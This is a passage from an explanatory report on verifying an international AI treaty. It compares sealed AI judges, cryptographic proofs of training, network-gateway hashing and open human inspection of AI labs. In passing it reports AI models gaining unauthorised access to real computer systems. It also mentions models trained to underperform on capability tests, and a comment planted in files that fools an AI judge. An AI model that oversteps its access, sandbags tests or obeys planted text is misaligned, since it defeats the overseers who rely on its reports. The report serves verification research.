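The low price depends on what B is looking for. If A changed 1% of the steps, complete proofs of 1,000 random steps would have about a 0.004% chance of missing all the changes, but they would cost $14 million, or 14% of the budget. If A changed only one step out of 100,000, the same 1,000 proofs would have a 1% chance of finding it.

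A limit on total computing is much easier to enforce. If A secretly trained on twice as much data as it declared, half the training steps would use data outside the commitment, and seven random checks would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those steps. B's device on the cables could also count the steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that such a check would cost $15,000 to $25,000. Enforcing this limit is the method's most convincing use, as long as A trains the model only on the machines that B is watching.

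Honest hosts could also fail. Chips occasionally make calculation errors without reporting them, and a run of this size might have 100 to 1,000 such errors. A cheat could try to pass off deliberate changes as these errors. A bug in the software that translates A's training code into the required format could also make an honest proof fail, although it would not let a false one pass.

The device on the cables also weakens the claim that none of B's equipment touches A's secrets, because it reads A's traffic. It releases only hashes, but A would still have to make sure it can't leak anything. Cankaya's plan relies on similar devices, whether the next step uses proofs or a sealed room. A small device that only computes hashes should be easier to inspect than a computer that can run an AI judge.

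A could avoid this problem by proving something about the finished model instead. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the host proves that a committed model reaches a claimed score on inputs the auditor has chosen. The time this takes doesn't depend on how long the training took, and is an estimated 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights. That estimate is the sum of times from separate tests of each operation on artificial data. A proof like this would show how the model performs, but not what A did to train it.

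### Questions with no exact answer

Suppose a treaty bans training runs that are meant to improve autonomous AI research. To prove compliance, somebody would have to write equations that take A's code, data and logs and return 1 for a banned run and 0 for any other. They might count the training tasks that involve machine learning and set a limit of 5%. But a run that teaches general programming could exceed the limit for innocent reasons, and A could stay below it by describing research tasks as software maintenance, in which case a valid proof would miss the violation. Faster proofs won't solve this, because the difficulty is in writing equations that correctly identify banned runs.

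AI models can have the opposite weakness, as Shumailov and colleagues found in a test with the colouring puzzle. They gave an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a thousand random networks of 5 to 25 dots and asked whether each colouring was correct. It answered correctly 35% of the time and accepted 14% of the correct colourings, so an honest host would have failed most inspections. An ordinary program can do the same task without error by checking each line in turn.

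The 35% figure is a poor guide to current models. The test was harder than necessary because the instructions banned the model from writing code. They also numbered the colours 1 to 3 but gave an example that included a colour 0, which might have led the model to reject some correct colourings. Models have improved a great deal since then, and Rowstron's more recent judge used Gemini 3 Pro with tools for searching files. A more useful finding is that Gemini 1.5 Flash was better at writing a program to check the colouring than at checking it directly.

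### Letting an AI choose the exact check

Shumailov and colleagues would leave exact calculations to ordinary programs or cryptography, but they suggest that the AI model could write the program or circuit. In the virology example, the model could label each paper by its likely purpose. An ordinary program would then count the labels, and A could prove that the count was correct and below the treaty limit, although the labels themselves could still be wrong.

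If the AI writes the check from the treaty and an agreed record format before it sees A's files, both sides can read the program and test it on invented data. If it writes the program after reading the files, the check may fit the evidence better, but the program could reveal a secret. For example, code that searched for an unusual training method would suggest that A uses it. The two sides could instead let the AI pick from a public list of checks, where a choice from 16 options would reveal at most 4 bits of information.

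Researchers have already designed proof systems that let auditors ask new questions after a developer has committed to its data. In ZkAudit, a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can then ask for the result of any exact function of the data and weights, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). B could use an AI model to devise these functions, and A could refuse any that would reveal too much.

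The host could also prove the output of an AI model that judges compliance. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose this for training data, using a public classifier to flag forbidden content in a random sample. The same method could extend to a full AI judge. A proof can't settle a question with no exact answer, such as whether a run was meant to improve autonomous research, but it can show that the agreed model output "compliant" when given that question and the committed files. The host could run the judge on its own computers and prove the result, without a sealed room.

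At Sable's speed, one chip could prove the judge's reading of a million tokens in about seven hours, if A divided them into pieces of 16,384 tokens. A judge that had to compare distant parts of the records would take longer. Developers would also have to adapt the method, because current systems are mainly designed to hide the weights, while here the judge's weights would be public and the files secret.

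The proof would show that the judge returned "compliant", but not that this verdict was right. The comment A planted in its files would work just as well, so B would receive a valid proof of the wrong verdict.

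## The case for human inspectors with open access

A human inspector who finds a strange comment in a file can ask the engineer who wrote it to explain, which none of the sealed designs allow. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) proposes that the United States and China place human inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies, a plan it calls whole-lab inspection. Choussat and Khoja work at the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit.

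The inspectors could enter offices and data centres and question staff. They could also read, but not change, the company's code, work logs, internal messages and records of computer use. The plan needs no information barrier because the inspectors are allowed to see the company's secrets.

In the virology example, B's inspector would open the folder, read the messages A's engineers sent each other in the week they added it, and interview two of the engineers separately. A could still lie, but its staff would have to tell the same story and the old messages would have to support it.

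Choussat and Khoja mainly want to enforce a slowdown in AI development. If a treaty banned AI systems from doing AI research on their own, inspectors would start with the jobs that use the most computing power and find out what each one is for. If it limited post-training, the later stage of training that gives a model particular skills, they would measure how much the model had improved and check which skills the training data covered. Such rules depend on purpose as much as on quantity, so the plan is a direct alternative to the sealed judge.

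The case for human inspectors with open access rests on three claims: AI companies already record nearly everything they do, states can easily steal the companies' secrets anyway, and waiting for privacy technology could delay an agreement for years.

### What companies record and who could read it

According to Choussat and Khoja, most AI companies record their employees' screens and keystrokes, partly to produce training data, and constantly log experiments. Inspectors would therefore need little new equipment beyond a read-only account.

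The closest thing to a trial so far took place at Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff interviewed Anthropic employees and saw information about unreleased models, including when training runs ended, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025.

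This access let METR form its own view. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed its early warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were very unsure what it showed overall. A sealed judge limited to two answers would have hidden that uncertainty. However, this was a friendly trial, because Anthropic had invited METR in.

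Inspectors with open access may not be able to read everything available to them. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that six people can't audit a leading AI company and expected them to spend most of their capacity just keeping up with the documents, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

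Hiring more people would be expensive. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, report that international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Thirty inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, which equals the annual budget of the main US federal agency for testing AI, according to Lee and Hedlin in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*.

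Choussat and Khoja would use AI to cope with the volume of records. Inspectors could direct the company's own AI agents, or outside ones they trust, to search for possible violations. An AI model would therefore read A's secrets under this plan too, but nothing would limit what it could tell the inspectors. It could quote a suspicious message, explain what was wrong with it and answer questions. The inspectors could then check the original and ask the people involved, which should make false alarms easier to correct.

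The AI's misses would be harder to correct, because nobody would look at most of the records it passed over. A misleading comment could fool this AI as easily as a sealed one. If the inspectors relied on the company's own agents, the host would also be supplying the measuring device, as in the nuclear designs.

Some records may be held outside the company. Many Chinese developers have rented computing power from data centres abroad, especially in Southeast Asia, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). An inspector based in Shenzhen would also need those data centres' records.

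A government could also move forbidden work to a secret site. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* objected that classified sites would stay closed to inspectors and that security agencies would resist giving up an advantage. The reply was that governments could track AI chips from the few factories that make them, and could treat a refusal to admit inspectors as grounds for coercion or even sabotage. That might deter some cheating, but B would be acting without evidence of what A was doing inside, and A might have refused only to protect unrelated military work.

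Neither government has this kind of access to its own companies today, so each would have to grant its rival more than it has yet demanded for itself. Lee and Hedlin note that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but the rules give no independent evaluator a continuing role inside a company, according to The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* reports that many of China's best technical experts work at private institutes with no power to examine companies' internal logs.

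### Whether the secrets are already lost

Choussat and Khoja argue that inspectors would learn little that a rival could not steal. Employees move between companies, publish research and describe breakthroughs on internal chat. A foreign state can bribe or threaten them, break into their company's network or plant spyware in its hardware. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that thieves have taken AI research from at least two leading companies, and says there have probably been many more thefts the public doesn't know about.

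But an inspector would learn things that a thief usually doesn't, because a thief gets whatever files are within reach and can't ask what they mean. An inspector could find out which of a thousand experiments failed, why the company abandoned a promising method and what it plans to try next. She could confirm with the engineers that a document was genuine and up to date. She would also see how the company protects its systems, which would help anyone trying to steal from it later.

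Anthropic evidently believes it still has secrets worth protecting. It redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The redactions would achieve little if rivals already had this information. METR's staff had seen the evidence, so the redactions hid it only from METR's readers. Under whole-lab inspection, rivals would see such evidence themselves.

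American companies are also trying to stop Chinese competitors from using distillation, which means training a model to imitate the output of a better one. A company that had stolen the better model would have less need to imitate it. This is weak evidence, though, because imitation may be cheaper and less risky than theft.

AI companies introduced several new controls in 2026, but few of the public ones were aimed at foreign spies:

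- OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).
- Anthropic added controls on outside cybersecurity tests after three of its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, as Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* reports.
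- OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them, Apollo Research, may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to the blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* by thezvi.

None of this shows that a company could keep out a great power's intelligence service, so the claim that states can steal AI secrets still looks sound. It is much less clear that inspection would therefore do the host little harm, because an inspector's access becomes more valuable as companies make theft harder.

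The treaty itself would make the secrets less valuable. For example, a faster training method is of limited use to B while both sides have agreed to slow down, though B's inspectors would still remember the method if the treaty collapsed.

### How much confidence open access could provide

The third claim, about delay, is easier to accept, since even the researchers working on secure hardware and on proofs about training expect to need a few more years. Choussat and Khoja would start with human inspectors and use the time gained to develop better tools.

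That plan makes sense only if the inspectors can provide enough confidence in the meantime. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of AI companies, based on how much deception the auditors could rule out. The table gives their January 2026 estimates. The dates for the top two levels are uncertain and assume large investments begin soon.

| Level | Typical audit | What it could still miss | Ready by |
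|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks on one system, with a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs and interviews across the company | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and the right to examine anything | Rigged monitoring equipment and compromised chips | Possibly early 2027 |
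| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by independent teams, with unannounced visits | Entirely new methods of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. AAL-3 requires an account of all the company's computing, backed by cryptographic evidence of where each record came from, and software that continuously monitors for undisclosed training. It also requires several accredited audit teams that can stay for years and are paid by someone other than the company. AAL-4 adds hardware attestation, company-wide logs that reveal tampering, and laboratory tests that destroy sample chips to look for hidden changes. The sealed room and the mathematical proofs also depend on much of this technology being developed.

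Whole-lab inspection would give human inspectors roughly the same access as AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues warn that a very sceptical party, expecting the company to exploit every opportunity to deceive, would still not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They suggest that checking an agreement between the United States and China may require AAL-4, which they call "treaty-grade". That suggestion conflicts with Choussat and Khoja's claim that a slowdown needs no new technology.

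The disagreement matters less for some rules than for others. An AAL-3 audit should detect most concealment and any major secret training run, if the auditors can account for the company's chips. Human inspectors might therefore be good enough to enforce a limit on the largest training runs, which are hard to hide from people who work in the building. They would offer much less assurance about a small secret project to fine-tune a finished model for weapons research.

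Reaching a political agreement could take longer than the engineering. When Anthropic's chief executive called for a slower pace in September 2026, both Washington and Beijing rejected the idea, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*. The American policy institute IFP recommends that the two governments use their new dialogue to start preparing verification measures. If the governments need several years to agree on a treaty, engineers can work on privacy technology in the meantime, and waiting for that technology does little harm. Open inspection is most advantageous if a sudden crisis makes both governments want a deal within months.

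A treaty could also combine human inspectors with a sealed judge. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality rules, or giving auditors an AI-written summary of material the company can't share directly. B's inspectors could have open access to staff, offices and ordinary records, while a sealed judge reads the training code.

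### Who carried out past inspections

Choussat and Khoja are encouraged by the American and Russian inspectors who counted warheads at each other's military bases. For thirteen years, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. But the treaties allowed inspectors to count and identify weapons, not to study how a warhead worked. Inspecting a whole AI lab would expose the equivalent of a warhead's design, so the precedent supports admitting foreign inspectors more than it supports giving them unlimited access.

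In nearly all agreements between two states, the inspectors worked for the states. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used a database from Uppsala University to study 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. The parties ran 58 of the 61 mechanisms in bilateral agreements, but only about half of those in agreements with more members. A body created by the treaty ran 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing organisation ran the other 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues used the same data but counted 33 treaties.

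If A and B let a jointly chosen machine decide whether they had complied, they would give up a task that pairs of states have almost always kept. This pattern suggests that each government would want its own people to examine the evidence, but it doesn't prove that they would refuse the machine. Earlier negotiators had no such machine to choose, and two countries seldom need an institution to organise their visits. The 61 mechanisms also come from far fewer agreements, so they don't represent 61 separate decisions.

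Challenge inspections, which a state can demand when it suspects a violation, show the opposite pattern. Institutions carried out 9 of the 13 in the database, although they ran only 21% of all mechanisms. Chennery and colleagues take this to suggest that an institution's credibility matters when the parties are adversaries. Andersson Sundén and colleagues add that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as politically motivated. An AI judge that the parties have agreed on might have the same advantage. However, 13 cases is a small sample, and they are concentrated in multilateral treaties, where institutions were already common.

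A and B could stay closer to past practice by treating the judge's answer as evidence instead of a ruling. B's inspectors would compare an answer of "compliant" with what they had seen on site, and B's government would make the final decision. If the answer didn't fit the rest of the evidence, B would have a reason to send the inspectors back.

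## Which treaty rules can be turned into questions for a sealed judge

A and B first need a question that the judge can answer from A's records, whether the answer counts as evidence or as a ruling. Much of the engineering work does not address this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI machines, explicitly excludes the questions of which uses a treaty should allow and whether declared uses comply. Baker and colleagues also focus on checking whether rules are followed, and describe writing good rules as a separate unsolved problem.

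A sealed judge would be of little use for many possible agreements. Harack and colleagues sort them into five families: sharing AI knowledge, sharing resources such as chips, pooling resources for a common project, preparing for AI emergencies, and regulating how states develop and use AI. A state that shares chips or knowledge mainly worries that the recipient will later use them against it, and a judge cannot settle that from existing records. In a joint project, the organisation in charge usually gives members enough information without a judge. Agreements on emergencies and regulation are the ones that require states to check what computers are doing. Harack and colleagues expect rules for AI-enabled weapons to remain much harder to verify than rules for data centres.

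In 2024, Wasil, Reed and colleagues expected treaty rules to limit computing power, require licences for training runs, or specify certain data and algorithms (*Verification methods for international AI agreements*). Later proposals would also restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed of these. This draft treaty would give international staff supervised access to training code and data, either on site or through an approved secure mechanism. That mechanism could be a sealed judge.

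Rules from these proposals differ in what somebody has to decide:

| Proposed rule | What somebody must decide | What could decide it |
|---|---|---|
| No training run above 10²⁴ operations | A quantity | An ordinary program |
| Only approved techniques in runs above 10²² operations | Identity | A program for exact copies, an AI judge for rewritten code |
| No military models trained on weapons data | Meaning | An AI judge |
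| No training methods designed to evade the limits | Purpose | An AI judge if the records are candid, otherwise people |
| States must share their best model | Identity, and whether a better model exists | No sealed question on its own |

### Quantities

The operations in the table are individual calculations, which AI papers call FLOP. The draft treaty would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and post-training of existing models that uses more than 10²³. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve any run above 10²².

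A program can estimate the total from a few numbers:

operations = chips × top speed × share of top speed used × seconds

Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, each running at half its top speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take just over a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. An AI judge would only add a risk of mistakes here, and A could also prove the total with cryptography.

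According to the draft's commentary, numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of words. The precedent given is the 1974 treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. But a cap still needs some definitions. If A stops a run after a month and resumes it under a new name, the treaty has to define whether that counts as one run or two. The drafters would also prefer to limit what a model can do, but they use a cap because nobody can confidently predict that before training.

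Some numerical limits depend on a judgment about meaning. Scher (2026) suggests in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a treaty could limit computer code to 5% of the training data and require the finished model to score below a threshold on tests of AI research skill. Somebody would have to decide whether a maths textbook containing short programs counts as code. As with the virology papers, an AI model could label the material and a program could then count it. The test score is easy to compare with the threshold, but A could train the model to do badly on the test. Scher notes that nobody can currently establish an upper limit on a model's abilities.

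### Identity

If a treaty allows only approved models, a program can hash the model in use and check whether the hash is on the approved list. Even a small repair to the model changes its hash, so the treaty has to specify whether a repaired model needs new approval.

Techniques are harder to match because each developer writes its own version of the code. Suppose the draft treaty's list of approved techniques includes a standard formula for adjusting a model's weights. A's code uses the formula but adds a step that makes training much faster. Comparing file names would not detect the added step, and comparing hashes would reject every developer's version. A capable judge could read the code and find the step.

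Scher considers this check especially valuable because it could expose research that A did somewhere else. According to a study Scher cites, developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips to come up with about half of the innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every group of chips that small, and a sealed judge sees only the records A has declared, so it can't answer "Did A do any banned research this year?" But A would probably want to use its discoveries in its large data centres, which B is monitoring. The judge might then catch A if it is asked "Does this training run use a technique that is not on the list?"

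Baker and colleagues' rule about sharing the best model has no such solution. A judge could confirm that the shared model outperforms all of A's declared models, but A might have a better one on a computer it never declared.

### Meaning

An AI judge is most useful when the records contain the answer but finding it requires understanding them. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could restrict military AI by limiting the use of weapons data in training. A judge checking the training data could recognise a missile guidance manual even if the inspected state had renamed it and removed the word "missile".

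Other rules of this kind are harder to define. Better training data can make a model more dangerous, so a treaty might ban "improvements" to data, but almost any careful selection of data could count as an improvement. Scher suggests a treaty could instead limit the amount of AI-written data, which models may write it, or which subjects it may cover. The first two limits are easier to check because they concern a quantity and a model's identity, but A could still improve its data in ways the rule doesn't mention.

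A treaty might also require a model's written reasoning to stay readable, so that people can spot dangerous plans. The judge could read a sample and report whether an educated person could follow it, but it could not tell from the text alone whether the model had reached its answer that way.

Sometimes nothing in the records shows what an output was for. Suppose a user asks one of A's models for a cheaper way to train a neural network. The judge can see the request and the reply, but a student and a secret laboratory might make the same request. Scher also warns that users could disguise banned research so that an automated check mistakes it for permitted work.

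### Purpose

The draft treaty restricts research that would "materially advance" towards artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It exempts research focused on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if that research doesn't advance general abilities. The judge would therefore have to consider both the researchers' aims and what their work might lead to. A's plans and messages may contain evidence of those aims, but they can't show what the work will lead to, and Scher calls the later effects of research inherently difficult to predict. For example, a better method for reading medical scans might also improve chatbots.

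A government that intends to cheat can also leave its aims out of the records or write down false ones. Scher suggests that developers register their research plans before they begin. The judge could then compare the work with the plan. If A had registered a translation project and half of the training tasks concerned chip design, the judge could report a mismatch without working out A's motive. Having registered a plan, A could also no longer claim that it had strayed into banned research by accident.

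The drafters rely mainly on people to enforce the research ban. *Article IX* of the treaty provides for interviewing researchers and tracking where they work. It also suggests placing auditors in organisations whose projects are hard to distinguish from banned research.

### One rule worked through

Suppose A and B agree on the rule "no post-training that improves autonomous AI research". Their first draft of the question might be:

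> Did this post-training improve the model's ability to do AI research on its own?

Two fair readers could disagree about each of these invented cases:

- A trains a model on ordinary programming tasks so that it can sell a better coding assistant. The model's score on an AI research test rises from 40% to 46%. One reader answers yes because the model improved. The other answers no because A was teaching it something else.
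- A trains a model on 5,000 AI research tasks, but the training fails and the score stays at 40%. The reader who looks at results now answers no, and the one who looks at aims answers yes.
- A trains a model to design and run safety tests on other models. One reader counts this as AI research. The other thinks the treaty was never meant to discourage it.

The draft question mixes an effect with a purpose, and the two sides can separate them. A program can test the model before and after the training and compare the scores. The judge then has to consider only what A chose to teach. Its new instructions might read:

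> Answer "not compliant" if the developer chose, created or gave extra weight to any training material in order to teach the model to do AI research on its own. Answer "unsure" if a necessary file is missing or if the definitions below support both answers. Otherwise, answer "compliant". **AI research** means inventing or testing ways to make general-purpose AI models more capable or cheaper to train. It does not include testing a finished model for dangerous behaviour. **On its own** means that the model chooses and carries out ten or more steps in a row without a person's approval. **Training material** includes tasks, example answers and the rules for rewarding the model. For example, 5,000 tasks in autonomous AI research are "not compliant" even if the model learned nothing from them. General programming tasks are "compliant" even if the model's research score rose.

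This version settles the three cases, but A could try to work around every definition. It could have the model stop for approval after nine steps, or describe its research as safety testing. The nuclear laboratories had the same problem with fixed thresholds, because the host could learn from them how much plutonium it could remove. A and B must also decide how large a side effect to tolerate. If they allowed the test score to rise by no more than five points, the program would reject A's coding assistant even though the judge had cleared it.

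### What happens after "unsure"

Without "unsure" as a third answer, the judge would have to guess in cases the drafters had not foreseen. But the treaty has to specify what happens when the judge answers "unsure", because this will affect how carefully A keeps its records.

Suppose, with invented numbers, the judge would catch a violation 60% of the time if A's records were tidy. If A muddles them, the judge catches it only 20% of the time and answers "unsure" 70% of the time. If an "unsure" has no consequences, A has cut its risk of being caught from 60% to 20%. If every "unsure" leads to a visit by human inspectors who find the violation half the time, A's risk is 20% + 35% = 55%, so it gains little by muddling its records.

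Treating every "unsure" as a violation would raise the risk to 90%. It would also punish honest hosts for badly written questions, which would give B a reason to keep the questions vague.

The treaty could therefore split "unsure" into two answers, although this would reveal slightly more about A's files. If the judge answered "unsure because records are missing", A would have a deadline to produce them. If it answered "unsure because the rule is unclear", A would not be blamed. A could then write an invented case that raised the same difficulty. Once the judge confirmed that the difficulty was the same, the negotiators could settle the invented case without seeing A's files.

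### Whether ordinary words have a right answer

Sceptics can object that even a well-drafted question in ordinary language does not determine an answer for every case. When two readers disagree about the coding assistant, there may be no fact that makes one of them wrong.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) reports how often five open models disagreed about whether chatbot replies complied with a rule. The models judged replies in 1,000 real conversations against 56 rules, which the researchers had adapted from the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of them.

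To measure how badly the judges were split, the researchers used entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the share of judges who gave the answer y. If all five agree, D is zero. With logarithms to base 2, a four-to-one split gives 0.72 and a three-to-two split gives 0.97. The researchers took the five rules with the most disagreement and tried 12 instructions on how to read them, such as to interpret the words narrowly. All the judges got the same instruction each time. Disagreement was usually at or near its highest when the judges had no instruction. But the instructions worked better for some rules than for others, and five judges can agree on a reading that the negotiators never intended.

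These rules were much vaguer than a treaty question with definitions and examples, and stronger models have since appeared. The results support careful drafting more than they support abandoning ordinary language. A and B could use the same measure before they sign by collecting invented cases, finding the ones that split a panel of readers most, revising the wording and testing it again.

The main reply to the sceptics is that courts and human inspectors also apply imprecise words, and states still use both. But courts keep their readings consistent by following earlier rulings and having higher courts review their decisions. Government agencies also publish guidance on vague laws. A sealed judge's verdicts could not serve as precedents in the same way, because nobody outside could read the facts behind them. The two sides could publish its verdicts on invented cases instead, although a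 cheat could study those too.

### Who controls the wording

Negotiators sometimes leave a phrase vague on purpose. He and colleagues point out that lawmakers are more willing to pass an ambiguous text because each can assume it has their preferred meaning. Two governments could likewise sign a ban on "autonomous AI research" while each understands the phrase differently. With a sealed judge, they would need to settle the meaning before the first inspection, and some treaties might fail over that disagreement. If they left the phrase vague to avoid the disagreement, the judge's makers would in effect choose the meaning.

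The draft treaty assigns this work to a Research Controls division, in which each member state would have a representative. The division would interpret the definitions of restricted research and could change them. In an emergency, the head of the treaty's technical body could immediately change the boundaries for thirty days. Any longer change would need approval from an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, either of which could veto the change.

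A veto would protect A from a question B had rewritten to catch it, but it would also let A block an overdue correction. Suppose an emergency change widens the definition on 1 March, A starts a run on 10 March that only the wider definition bans, and the change lapses at the end of the month because A vetoes it. If the judge reads the records in April, the treaty has to specify which wording applies.

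### Old questions and old records

Even a well-written question will become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations could, after three years, produce a model that would have needed 27 times as much computing at the start. The draft's research ban is meant to slow this trend, and the draft allows its compute limits to be changed.

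As new techniques appear, a list of approved techniques becomes too strict, because it excludes harmless ones until somebody adds them, while a list of banned techniques becomes too lax. Definitions can also miss a change in how developers work. The draft's definition of AI methods leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's weights. If developers learned to turn a finished model into a much better researcher with instructions and software tools alone, the judge would keep answering "compliant" to the question about post-training.

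B will therefore want to ask new questions about old records. If scientists found in 2029 that a certain kind of logic puzzle, which had seemed harmless, teaches models to do AI research, B could ask whether A used such puzzles in 2027. A could not remove them from the files undetected, because B would still hold the hashes from that year. The prospect of later questions might deter A from exploiting a gap in the wording that only A had noticed.

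An honest host would also have reason to worry. A may have followed the 2027 rules exactly and now be judged under different ones. It would have to keep its most sensitive records for years without knowing what B might ask about them, and each extra answer would reveal a little more. Shumailov and colleagues propose a scheme that would let A refuse any prompt it had not agreed to, but old records would then be of little use to B.

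One compromise would be to fix the version of the question for each training run on the day the run starts. Only that version could produce a finding of "not compliant". B could ask a few new questions about old records each year, and the answers could justify a human inspection or a change to the rule, but not a penalty for work that was legal at the time. The treaty could also set a date after which A may destroy the records.

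## Whether the judge is shown the real and complete records

Even a judge that never made a mistake would clear a guilty host that had edited its records. In the virology example, A could remove the weapons papers from the copy of its training data that it loads onto the judge's computer. The judge would find nothing suspicious in that copy and would rule A compliant.

B therefore needs assurance that the records are authentic and complete. Records are authentic if they describe what really happened, for example if the code in the files is the code A ran. They are complete if they cover everything A ran. A could hand over genuine records of nine training runs and leave out the tenth. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, warn that an automated inspector may pass a system that breaks the rules if it lacks facts that would change its answer.

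Baker and colleagues split completeness into two tasks. B has to account for everything A's known data centres did and make sure A has no hidden ones. Most of the proposed technology helps only with the first task.

### From the network cable to the judge

Suppose a customer asks one of A's AI models a question on 3 March, and in September B wants the judge to read the exchange. Cankaya and four co-authors designed a way to do this in June 2026, in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*:

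1. Every cable between A's AI data centre and the outside world passes through a gateway. As the answer leaves, a processor in the gateway hashes it and sends B only the hash.
2. A keeps the question and answer in readable form, with a note of which hash covers them.
3. In September, B names a hash from 3 March, and A sends the matching question and answer to the auditing environment where the judge works.
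4. Computers there turn the answer back into the original stream of data and check it against B's hash.

If the hashes match, the judge can read the exchange.

Data travels in packets, and the gateway might hash 150 of them at a time. If one answer fills 120 packets and the next fills 70, the first hash covers all of the first answer and the first 30 packets of the second. A has to keep track of exactly which packets each hash covers, or it could fail to reproduce a hash even from genuine records.

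B supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A receives a copy of all of this processor's output through the same kind of glass splitter that Cankaya would use in the sealed room. A can check that the output contains only correct hashes, so neither side has to trust the other's processor.

Packets also contain arbitrary numbers, such as connection identifiers, which A could choose so that they encode a hidden message. The gateway replaces them with random numbers that neither side controls. To generate each one, each side's device commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and combine them. For instance, if A's device commits to 6 and B's to 8, they might add the two and keep the last digit, 4. A can't control the result, because it had to choose 6 before it saw the 8.

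B could work out a very short message from its hash. If each hash covered only one token, B could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and look up the match. The proposed fix is to send at least ten tokens at a time, or to hash many packets together.

Storing the records would be affordable. A data centre with 100,000 AI chips would have to keep at most about 1,260 petabytes of readable records a year. The hard drives would cost roughly €22.5 million, less than 1% of the data centre's cost.

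But the gateway can't detect work that stays inside the building. A training run might go on for weeks with almost no outside traffic, so the design tries to stop A from getting the results of secret work out, rather than from doing the work. Cankaya and colleagues are also working on devices for the cables between A's machines, similar to the one that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need for their proofs about training. In June 2026, the gateway existed only as a design and a slow software simulation. Cankaya's team expected a small group of engineers to need a few months to build a demonstration.

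### Running the computation again

A matching hash confirms that the text in A's record is the text that crossed the cable, but not that the declared model wrote it. A might have used a banned model instead. To check, computers in the auditing environment can replay the exchange by giving the declared model the same question and comparing its answer with the recorded one.

The same model can give different answers to the same question, because of the rounding differences that also cause trouble in the sealed room. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, cite an experiment in which a large open model gave 80 different answers to one question asked 1,000 times with all deliberate randomness turned off. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, sent one prompt to an OpenAI model 20,000 times with identical settings and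 found that the answers diverged at only a few points. If B demanded an exact match, it would accuse honest hosts, but if it accepted any plausible answer, A could cheat.

The DiFR method measures how far an answer departs from the replay. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software then adds some randomness and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + temperature × random number

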